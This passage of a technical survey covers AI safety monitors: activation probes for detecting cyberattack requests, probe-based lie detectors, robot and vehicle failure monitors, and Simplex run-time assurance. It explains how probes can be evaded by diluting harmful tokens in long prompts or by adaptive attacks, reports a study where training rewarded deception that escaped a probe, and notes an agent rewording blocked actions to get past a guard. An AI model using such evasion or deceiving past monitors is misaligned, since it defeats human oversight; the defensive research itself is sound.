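A guard model has to read the whole prompt again, although the main model has already done so. A probe reuses that work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now runs probes based on this research on its servers. The simplest kind works like this:

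1. Gemini processes the prompt as usual, and the software copies the activations from one layer near the middle. For each token this is a list of numbers, x.
2. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token, w · x.
3. It averages the scores over all the tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

An 8-billion-weight Llama model represents each token with 4,096 activations at each layer, so a probe that reads one layer needs 4,096 weights, or 8 KB at 16 bits. The probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands of features that people can inspect.

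Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0, and ten consecutive tokens asking for malware score 4 each while every other token scores −1. The probe flags a 20-token prompt, which averages 1.5. If an attacker hides the same ten tokens in a 1,000-token document, the average drops to −0.95 and the request gets through. Kramár and colleagues' best design instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, which is 4 for both prompts here. This let them detect attacks in long prompts without training on long prompts, which cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones.

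Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a guard, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the combined system, the probe classified cases where its score was very low or very high and passed the remaining 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On a phone, that second opinion would have to come from either a local guard, which takes up memory, or a cloud guard, which receives the doubtful prompts. Uploading 8% of prompts is better for privacy than uploading all of them, but the doubtful ones may well be the most sensitive. A probe also works only with the model it was trained for, and only after that model has started processing the prompt. A separate guard can reject a prompt before the main model uses any energy on it.

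Google's users can't see or change a probe that runs on its servers, but anyone running an open model on their own device can delete its probe or test attacks against it until one works. Even on Google's servers, the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. On-device probes are better suited to phones whose maker controls the software, or to catching outside attacks, such as malicious text on a web page, when the phone's owner wants the protection.

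### Lie detectors and small models

A probe can also look for signs that a model is saying something it represents internally as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, from July 2026, is useful here because it covers both model size and quantization. However, the probe in this study monitors training data, not a device in use. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a linear probe to separate truthful answers from deceptive ones, using the activations at the end of each answer.
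2. They run the probe over pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. If the probe flags the lie, a careful judge compares the pair and usually prefers the truth. If the lie gets past, a cheaper judge compares them and usually prefers the lie. The researchers simulated both judges, so that a flagged lie won about 12% of the time and an undetected one about 73%.
3. They train the model on these preferences and count how many of its new answers are deceptive and also escape the probe.

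The probe's threshold was set to catch 99% of known lies. After training, undetected deception was 34% for the Llama model with 1 billion weights and 14% for the one with 405 billion. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights showed the same trend. These rates are far above 1%, probably because the training rewards the lies that the probe misses.

Quantizing the 70-billion-weight Llama from 16 bits to 4 made no measurable difference to undetected deception at any threshold tested. This is encouraging for probes on compressed models, but no phone can hold a model of that size. The standard set-up also used 4-bit weights for all the other models, so the 34% at 1 billion weights already includes any harm from quantization. Small models may tolerate quantization less well, as Kadadekar's and other results on refusals suggest.

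The study gives developers reason to doubt that a lie detector will work as well on a model small enough for a phone as it does on a large one. Because the training deliberately rewarded undetected lies, the study doesn't show that phone assistants lie in 34% of their answers. It also doesn't show that a probe running on a phone would miss 34% of lies. The cause of the trend is uncertain. Small models may represent truth less clearly, or they may respond differently to the training. Meta also made the 1-billion-weight version of Llama by pruning and distillation, so size isn't the only difference between it and the largest versions.

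False alarms could be the bigger problem. A developer can make almost any probe catch 99% of lies by lowering its threshold, but a weak probe will then also flag many truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that false alarms rose to impractical levels when the probe's training data differed from the data it was used on. People ask a phone assistant about almost anything, so a developer would need to train the probe on a wide range of questions. The developer would also need to train it on the compressed model itself, and count both the truthful answers it flags and the lies it misses.

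## Detecting a robot's or vehicle's failure before the deadline

Someone using a phone assistant can wait a few seconds for a guard model to finish. A vehicle keeps moving while its monitor runs, so even a correct alarm can come too late to prevent an accident.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. The fault might be a pedestrian the car has failed to recognise, a slipping grip or a camera blinded by snow. For a vehicle, the delay adds directly to the stopping distance:

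stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 400 ÷ 12 = 33 m to stop. A delay of 0.15 seconds before braking adds 3 m, and a delay of 1.5 seconds adds 30 m. If the unrecognised pedestrian is 40 m ahead, the car with the shorter delay stops after 36 m. With the longer delay, it has only 10 m left when it starts braking, and it hits the pedestrian at about 17 m/s, even though the alarm was correct in both cases. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that in robots, too, a safety check that adds delay can make a correct decision ineffective.

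Computing time is only one part of the delay. If a monitor processes each camera image in a millisecond but needs ten images to detect a failure, detection takes a second at ten images a second. For the car in the example, the delay can be at most (40 − 33.3) ÷ 20 = 0.33 seconds, and the monitor's worst-case delay, not just its average, has to stay within that limit.

### Whether quantization makes a robot react faster

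Many monitors use the activations or planned movements of the policy, the model that controls the robot, so they can't raise an alarm until the policy has run. Quantizing the policy should shorten that wait. By the bandwidth rule for text generation, a 4-bit model could run up to four times as fast as a 16-bit one.

In practice, a 4-bit model often runs slower than its 16-bit version. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran the same 4-bit files of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on three NVIDIA processors. On the L4, a small data-centre card, the 4-bit files ran 4 to 14% faster than the 16-bit models when the kernels (the low-level multiplication routines) worked in 8-bit integers. On the Jetson AGX Thor, the only robot computer of the three, the same kernels took up to 1.93 times as long as the 16-bit model. Kernels that convert the weights back to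 16 bits before multiplying were slower than the 16-bit model on all three processors.

The bandwidth rule fails here because π0.5 spends little time on the kind of work the rule describes. The model reads 968 tokens of images and instructions in a single pass, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, and unpacking 4-bit weights only adds work. A small separate network, the action expert, then computes the movements in ten short passes. It has 13% of the weights but takes 63% of the processor's time, and every method that Bukhari and colleagues ran on π0.5 left the action expert at 16 bits. On an H100, one run of the official software took 130.5 milliseconds. The layers that quantization targets took only 11 of those, so the run would still take 119.5 milliseconds if they took no time. Compiling the unquantized model, which removes much of the overhead between operations, made it 3.8 times as fast.

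Quantization reliably saved memory. On the Thor, it cut π0.5's memory use from 7.2 GiB to about 3.4 GiB. That could make room for a monitor, but it wouldn't give the monitor any more time to run. The timings come from 50 runs on an otherwise idle processor, so they are typical values rather than worst cases.

Quantization can save a lot of time when the full model doesn't fit in memory. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) ran StreamVLN on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. StreamVLN is an 8-billion-weight model that guides a robot through a building using written instructions. At 16 bits, the board had to reread part of the model from storage for every token, and one step took 14.0 seconds on average. A 4-bit version took 0.67 seconds, but another 4-bit version, run with different software that unpacked the weights slowly, took 21.2 seconds.

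The model plans four actions at a time. Each plan takes about 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it before the first action, so the longest wait is well above the average of 0.67 seconds. As with other action chunks, the robot can't react to anything new until the next plan.

A much smaller model can react sooner. *LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with 256 million 4-bit weights on a Jetson Orin. It took 150.5 milliseconds on average, and the slowest of 300 runs took 151.0. A limit of 12 tokens per answer helps keep the time steady, but the test doesn't prove that no run will take longer. The paper also didn't measure whether the robot completes any task, so the result shows that the model is fast enough but not that it chooses the right movements.

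### Whether quantized policies still complete their tasks

Bukhari and colleagues also counted successes in more than 180,000 simulated attempts at household tasks. The tests were closed-loop, meaning each movement changes what the robot sees next, so small errors can add up. On LIBERO, the standard set of tasks, almost every 4-bit model succeeded about as often as its 16-bit original. LIBERO-plus makes the tasks harder by changing the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and other details. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-plus for 4-bit weights, with changes in percentage points.

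| Policy | Success at 16 bits | Change with round-to-nearest, AWQ or GPTQ | Change with a method designed for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.6% | −0.2 to +0.2 | −2.3 (ActQuant) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 73.0% | −1.3 to +0.1 | −4.9 (ActQuant) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 78.2% | −0.6 to +0.2 | −4.2 (QuantVLA) |
| UniVLA | 52.5% | −4.3 to −1.5 | not tested |

The general methods did better than the ones designed for robots, and plain rounding did as well as AWQ and GPTQ. With QuantVLA, the loss grew with the size of the change. At the highest difficulty level, GR00T's success rate fell from 56.2% to 43.8%. Running the same 16-bit π0.5 file in ActQuant's software instead of Bukhari and colleagues' own lowered its success rate by 3.7 percentage points. The −2.3 in the table is relative to that lower rate.

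A quicker test, which compares the quantized model's movements with recorded ones, did not predict these losses. For π0.5, AWQ and ActQuant had almost the same movement error, but only ActQuant reduced the number of successes. The test also did not reveal a serious fault in AWQ. On one camera frame, an activation exceeded the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and the program running the policy crashed. A robot therefore also needs a way to detect that its policy has stopped responding.

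EdgeVLN's success rate barely changed at 4 bits, falling from 57.7% to 57.3%, but dropped to 46.0% at 2 bits.

### Why EdgeVLN checks the stop action separately

StreamVLN ends each task by choosing a stop action to signal arrival. This differs from an emergency stop, but the task fails if the model chooses it at the wrong moment. In 1,839 simulated episodes, the 4-bit model came close enough to the goal in 64.1% but stopped there in only 57.3%. The gap was about as large at 16 bits, so quantization did not cause it.

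Jonna and colleagues therefore added a small network that uses activations the model has already computed to estimate how close the robot is to the goal. If the estimated closeness rises above a threshold and then falls by a set margin, the network stops the robot. The check adds only 0.013 seconds per step on average, but it can't stop the robot until the robot seems to be moving away from the goal.

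The check raised the success rate to 58.0%, correcting 26 failed episodes but causing 13 successful ones to fail. Jonna and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same episodes, so they treat the gain as an upper bound. Similar checks that used image features instead, with or without the text of the instruction, lowered the success rate to between 45.5% and 54.8%.

### Monitors from microseconds to seconds

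The following monitors look for failures in different signals:

- Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a probe to estimate how much of the task remains.
- Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, score the current camera image and also predict the result of the next movements.
- Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, track how wrong a car's predictions of other vehicles' movements turn out to be. They call their method DC-MMD.
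- Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines a check on the consistency of the robot's plans with a large vision-language model that watches the video. The combination is called Sentinel.

| Monitor | Average computing time | Hardware | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms after each policy run | RTX A6000 (workstation) | 64% | 5% |
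| ReAP | 9.7 ms per image, plus 14.1 ms per policy run | A800 (server) | 83% with OpenVLA, 85% with π0 | 28% with OpenVLA, 3% with π0 |
| DC-MMD | under 0.01 ms per time step | not named | 95% | 24–39% |
| Sentinel, consistency check | about 157 ms per policy run | A800 (server) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sentinel, GPT-4o | 14.0 s per reply | cloud | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The computing times are not worst cases, and none of the named hardware is a robot computer. Each team used its own tasks, so the error rates can't be used to rank the monitors. The time for the consistency check comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested it against ReAP.

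### Detectors that read camera images

The earliest of these monitors checked whether a camera image looked different from the training images. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put such a detector on a Duckiebot, a small model car. The detector brought the car to an emergency stop in 87.5% of braking tests.

The next step was to make these detectors faster. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m during a one-second detection and 2.8 m during a 100-millisecond one. They tuned two detectors for a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4 by changing the image preprocessing and the number format. Response time fell by 37.5% for one and 51.2% for the other, while AUROC, which measures how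 well a score separates two groups, fell by 3.5% and 0.7%.

Shrinking images too far can hide one hazard while leaving another visible. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, one detector still recognised unusual brightness fairly well (AUROC 0.82) but did no better than chance on rain (0.50). It also combined evidence from the last 20 images, or one second of video, so faster computing could remove only part of its delay. Yuhas and colleagues added the rain and snow digitally and measured whether the detector noticed the weather, not whether the weather caused the car to make mistakes.

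### Probes on the policy's activations

Bhardwaj and colleagues train their probe only on successful runs of π0.5. At each moment, the correct label is the share of the run that remains, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. During use, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that should remain after that much time:

score = estimated share remaining − expected share remaining

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of the task remains at that point, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. The probe has about 2,000 weights, so it would add almost nothing to the running time even on a small robot. But each estimate has to follow a run of the policy, and the monitor can't detect a failure until the robot has fallen behind.

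That second wait is long. In simulation, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the probe had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through the run, 19% of them by halfway and 64% by the end. The first alarm came 60% of the way through on average. An alarm that late may still save a robot from wasting time on a failed task, but it would not protect a hand in the robot's path.

On a real robot arm, the monitor's AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be just a few spilled beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78, the highest of the monitors they tested. However, the unweighted mean of the six task scores is 0.72, below the 0.76 of FAIL-Detect, another monitor that uses the same activations. The reported average may weight the tasks unequally.

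### Predicting the result of the next movement

ReAP combines a detector and a predictor. The detector, trained on successful and failed runs, gives each camera image a risk score. The predictor takes the current image and the policy's planned movements, estimates what the detector would compute from the image after those movements, and scores the risk from that estimate. In principle, this allows an alarm before the robot makes a bad movement. The predictor relies on the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues retrained it with all of them set to zero, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

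Either part can raise the alarm, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. If each part wrongly flags 15% of successful runs, together they may flag up to 30%. With OpenVLA, the two parts together flagged 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) at thresholds meant to give each a 15% false-alarm rate.

With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came on average 8% of the run before the failure began, or about 43 of 535 frames. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark when each failure began, so the timing is approximate. Early alarms can also be false alarms that happen to come before a real failure. Diff-DAgger, a rival method that measures the policy's uncertainty, warned even earlier with π0 and caught 99% of failures, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged about 93% of successful runs.

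ReAP averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. The policy and the predictor ran on a remote server, and only the image detector ran on a local graphics card. The robot continued after each alarm, so the test doesn't show whether the alarms could have prevented failures.

### Waiting for errors to accumulate

A self-driving car constantly predicts where nearby vehicles will go and can later compare the predictions with what happened. A single large error may mean only that another driver braked suddenly. DC-MMD therefore looks for a lasting change in the pattern of errors:

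1. It pairs each error with the one before it and collects the pairs into blocks of 50 time steps.
2. It computes D, the distance between the pairs in the block and those seen in normal driving.
3. It updates a running total, W = max(0, previous W + D − 0.05), and raises an alarm when W passes a threshold.

In normal driving, D averages about 0.05, so W stays near zero. If snow raises D to 0.15, W grows by 0.10 with each block.

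The update takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond, but the delay before an alarm was about 17.5 time steps. At ten steps a second, that is 1.75 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 35 m. Guo and Su define this delay as a worst-case average, which assumes the change begins at the least favourable moment but averages over random variation, so any single delay can be longer. The 17.5-step figure is hard to reconcile with blocks of 50 steps, since a change at the start of a block would go unnoticed until the block ended. In a note on computation, Guo and Su mention a sliding window, which could shorten the wait.

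The true delay is probably longer still, because if the car predicts 3 seconds ahead, it can't calculate the full error until those 3 seconds have passed. Reducing false alarms would also lengthen the delay. Guo and Su give the average time to a false alarm in this test as about 2, without a unit. If 2 is an exponent of ten, the average is 100 steps, or about 10 seconds. DC-MMD was still faster than the other methods they tested at a similar false-alarm rate. It would mainly be useful for detecting when conditions have become unsuitable for the car's predictions, not for triggering emergency braking.

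### Large models that watch in parallel

GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer Agia's questions about a robot's video. A car at 20 m/s would travel 280 m in that time. Sentinel therefore doesn't make the robot wait for the answer. It uses the vision-language model to check for slow failures, such as a robot stalling or smoothly putting an object in the wrong place, and the consistency check to look for erratic movements.

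The consistency check compares successive plans where they overlap. If the robot plans 16 movements and carries out 8 before planning again, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. If the policy switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the overlapping parts will differ. The check samples many plans each time, because a policy may have several good options, and adds up the differences over the run. Although the check is described as fast, this sampling slows it down. In Liu and colleagues' test, it raised the time per policy run from 67 to 224 milliseconds.

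The two parts catch different failures. In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures. The two parts together caught 93%, but their false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. When a real robot pushed a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

Agia measures detection time from the start of the run, not from the start of the failure. For the chair, GPT-4o's average was 12.9 seconds, which is less than it needs for one reply, so the figure seems to exclude the wait for the reply. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a cloud model still needs a working connection. Liu and colleagues ran RoboMeter, a vision-language model trained on robot videos, in 109 milliseconds on a server card. Its balanced accuracy was about the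 same as that of ReAP's image detector, which took 10 milliseconds.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect wrong predictions, not just unfamiliar inputs. If a car recognised every pedestrian in its first snowfall, a detector of unfamiliar images would still raise a false alarm. If the car then missed a pedestrian on a familiar sunny street, the detector would not catch the error. In their experiments on image datasets, the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best at catching errors.

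The *LoopQ* results show that unfamiliar conditions are a worse warning sign of failure for a robust robot policy than for a fragile one. A perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would flag every LIBERO-plus attempt. At 16 bits, π0.5 completes 86.6% of these attempts, so about 87% of the alarms would be false. UniVLA fails on 47.5% of the same kind of task, so nearly half of the alarms would be right. With either policy, the detector would miss every failure under normal conditions.

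In one of Agia's simulations, a robot had to close a box under unfamiliar conditions, and its policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs wrongly flagged all of these successes, while the consistency check flagged only 7%. But in another task, a detector of the same kind did well because unfamiliar conditions and failures happened to coincide.

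Some of Liu and colleagues' results support using unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. RND, which learns only from successful runs and flags whatever differs from them, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 with π0, about the same as ReAP, which also learns from failures. Monitors that learn from failures can also be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.77 to 0.68 on tasks absent from its training data.

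Guérin and colleagues are right about how to judge a monitor, but an unfamiliar input can still be a useful early warning. A camera detector can react to the first snowy image, before the car has made any mistake, while DC-MMD detects a problem only after errors accumulate. Stopping for every snowfall would be impractical, but slowing down is less disruptive. At 10 m/s instead of 20, the car in the first example needs only 8 m to brake. It can wait up to 3.2 seconds before braking and still stop short of the pedestrian, compared with 0.33 seconds at the higher speed.

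## Simple verified fallback controllers

The monitors above all miss some failures, because each relies on imperfect signs that a learned model is failing. Aerospace engineers often take a different approach, called run-time assurance. They leave the complex controller unverified and put a small, verified system between it and the motors. This system can take control at any time. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The verified part may be little more than a braking rule and a check, so it can fit on a very small device, and it doesn't have to grow with the model.

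### How Simplex works

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller proposes commands, and it can be a neural network of any size or a person. The safe controller does something simple that engineers can analyse fully, such as braking as hard as possible. The decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the motors.

The decision module can't simply wait until something goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is still permitted, but no brakes can save it. The module therefore works with a smaller set, the recoverable region, which contains only the states from which the safe controller can avoid harm indefinitely. At every control step it does the following:

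1. It reads the current state and the advanced controller's command.
2. It predicts the state one step later if the system carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, it passes the command on.
4. Otherwise it switches to the safe controller.

The argument that this keeps the system safe has four premises:

1. Engineers can write safety as a set of permitted states.
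2. The decision module sees the true state.
3. The check and the switch always finish in time.
4. The safe controller can keep the system in permitted states from any point at which it may have to take over.

If the system starts in the recoverable region, it stays there, because at each step either the advanced controller's command or the safe controller keeps it there. This holds however badly the advanced controller behaves, so nobody has to verify, interpret or trust it, and a developer can quantize, prune or replace it without repeating the proof.

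*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version and also states explicitly that the advanced controller must have no route to the motors except through the check. A rule that skips the check whenever the model's reported confidence is high would break the guarantee.

### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

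In this case the unverified advanced controller is the pilot. The permitted states are those above the terrain plus a buffer, and the aircraft gets its state from its navigation system and a digital terrain map. The safe controller has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path is about to enter the buffer.

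Auto GCAS also will not intervene when its assumptions may not hold, for example if the aircraft is too slow to pull up or a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if it intervened with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies into the ground. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Even if those pull-ups were a random sample of emergencies, they would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550. Commercial aviation requires evidence that the worst failures happen less than once in a billion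 flight hours, which testing on this scale can't provide.

### How worst-case execution time enters the proof

The third premise is about computing time. The decision module can intervene only once per control period, so the period is its hard deadline, and the worst-case times must fit within it:

control period ≥ worst-case time of the check + the safe controller + the switch

The advanced controller can make the situation worse during one period, so the module must switch early enough to allow for that. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If the advanced controller accelerates for a full period before the robot brakes, the robot needs 1.42 m with a period of 0.1 seconds and 1.88 m with a period of 0.2 seconds. A slower check therefore forces the robot to stay further from obstacles, and if the check has no known time limit, no distance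 is provably enough.

The advanced controller's running time does not appear in the formula. If its command hasn't arrived by the end of the period, the module uses the safe controller's command. A vision-language-action model that takes 300 milliseconds on one run and two seconds on the next can therefore stay outside the verified part. It can still send chunks of future actions, and the module can check each action when it is due. Slow runs make the robot perform worse but don't affect the proof.

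However, the network must not slow down the check, which could happen if both share a board's memory, as on the Jetson Orin Nano in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026). *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that avoids this by putting the safe controller and decision module on a separate chip. Separation also adds some delay. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the extra communication was negligible for a rover with a 100-millisecond deadline but could take up a significant part of a pendulum controller's 4-millisecond period.

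Some small neural networks have predictable enough timing to go inside the verified part. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), the software for a model race car was guaranteed to finish within 82.83 milliseconds, under its 100-millisecond deadline. The guarantee depended on fixed-point arithmetic, because the timing of floating-point calculations was too hard to predict.

### Neural Simplex: returning control

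In the original Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge after a switch. That is acceptable in an emergency, but a delivery robot needs to resume normal operation after braking. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the neural network. The system simulates the network's behaviour for a number of steps and switches back only if the simulation would not trigger another switch to the safe controller. A simpler version switches back once the system is far enough from the switching boundary. An error in either rule does not endanger anyone, because the original check still applies at every step.

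Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the safe controller is in charge. The network continues to produce commands, which are not carried out, and the training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. In a simulated pendulum test, networks trained on the safe controller's corrections produced an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 runs, while networks penalised for their own bad commands never did. A developer who trains a robot behind a safety filter may therefore get a model that depends on the filter.

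The pendulum networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A robot computer that barely has room to run a model with billions of weights could use the rule for switching back, but it probably couldn't retrain the model.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the backup

For complex systems the fourth premise is often the hardest to prove. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check at run time, so the backup controller can itself be an unverified network. Each step works like this:

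1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller writes a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a situation that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every state is permitted and the ending is safe, the plan replaces the one in storage. If not, the module keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

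The system stores only plans that have passed the check, so it stays safe even if both controllers fail or the check runs late. Engineers still have to verify the decision module and its model of the physics, and supply an initial safe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks that other researchers had built by compressing a collision-avoidance lookup table of several hundred gigabytes. These networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft. The aircraft were required to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, and the results table shows the smallest distance between any two of them.

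| Aircraft | Compressed networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but pushed all of them far off course, while Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as the rule required. The simulation assumes that every aircraft follows the shared plan, but an aircraft from outside the group would not.

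The check also takes a lot of computation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft in sequence would run less than 4 times faster than real time, so the two seconds between decisions would be enough to simulate only about 7 seconds of flight, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Parallel processors or faster code could close the gap. Until then, late checks would leave the aircraft on their stored plan, which is safe but does not take them where they were meant to go.

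The alternative is to calculate the recoverable region in advance, which means the check takes little computation but usually gives a smaller region and more unnecessary switches. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts methods for Simplex by how they make this trade-off.

### A perception network that misreports the state

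A decision module that relies on the perception network it is supposed to guard will miss whatever the network misses. One remedy is to add a second, simpler detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which a geometric program searches lidar data for obstacles. Under stated conditions, the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, it would be guaranteed to detect a half-metre obstacle up to 40 m away, and the car would have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

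Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose network failed to detect an obstacle in its lane. The car crashed in all ten runs when it relied on the network alone, but stopped in time in all ten with the lidar check.

This makes the second premise easier to defend but doesn't remove it, since the proof assumes that the lidar works. Wan and colleagues show that there is a limit no monitor can overcome. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Then:

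α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of allowing the action when it is dangerous, β is the chance of blocking it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If fog makes an empty road and a blocked one look identical, a monitor that allows driving on at most 1% of blocked roads must also stop the vehicle on at least 99% of empty ones. A better sensor can change this, as can a lower speed that is safe in both situations, but a larger model or a faster chip can't.

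### A crowded road with no safe stop

For a slow robot in a warehouse, stopping is nearly always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, but it can circle, and Hobbs and colleagues describe safe orbits that serve the same purpose for spacecraft. A car on a busy motorway may have neither option, because the driver behind may hit it if it stops in its lane, and the hard shoulder may be occupied.

Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that all obstacles stand still. Their proof also covers obstacles that are moving away, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem. Their safe controller can only brake to a stop. A developer in this position can still prove a weaker guarantee, such as that the car never drives into a stationary object it can detect. This is useful, but it would not protect a cyclist who swerves into the lane.

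### A monitor that switches too often

A decision module that rejects every command would still satisfy the safety proof, so the proof does not show that people will tolerate the system. The developers of Auto GCAS took tolerance so seriously that they ranked "prevent collisions" below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up, and decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

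Bansal and colleagues' lidar check can make a car too cautious. When the unnoticed obstacle stood in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the car finished all ten routes using the network alone. With the lidar check, it finished only one, because it kept braking for the obstacle. When the check also received lane positions from the network, the car finished seven.

That improvement lets unverified information into the verified part. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the lane positions are correct, and they argue that a car needs correct lane positions anyway. However, the same network produces the lane positions and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so one fault could plausibly corrupt both. They calculate that the risk in that case can be higher than with the lidar check alone.

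### A language model whose harm is not a physical state

A phone assistant easily meets the fourth premise because it has no momentum and can always fall back on declining to answer. The first premise is the problem, because nobody can write down the set of all harmful answers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that the safety layers around such models typically lack both a certified operating region and a verified fallback with formal switching conditions.

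Developers can replace the decision module with a guard model, but then the decision is a statistical judgement. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes this kind of gate for AI agents that change cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces its approval procedure, but its judgement about whether a change is sensible is probabilistic.

Such judgements become less reliable when the model can try again. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly accepts a bad proposal 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 10 bad proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and with 50 proposals it is 92%. If the check makes the same error every time, retrying makes no difference. A phone agent that keeps rewording a blocked action could eventually get it past a guard that rarely makes mistakes.

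Part of an agent's behaviour does fit the Simplex scheme. A rule that no payment may exceed 50 euros or go to a recipient outside an approved list is easy to write and takes microseconds to check. Refusing the payment is a safe fallback. But a payment can pass this check even if the user didn't want it. Existing safety filters for vehicles have a similar gap. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), they mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on the road, and don't check whether a high-level command still leaves the car able to complete its mission.

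### Foundation models inside the scheme

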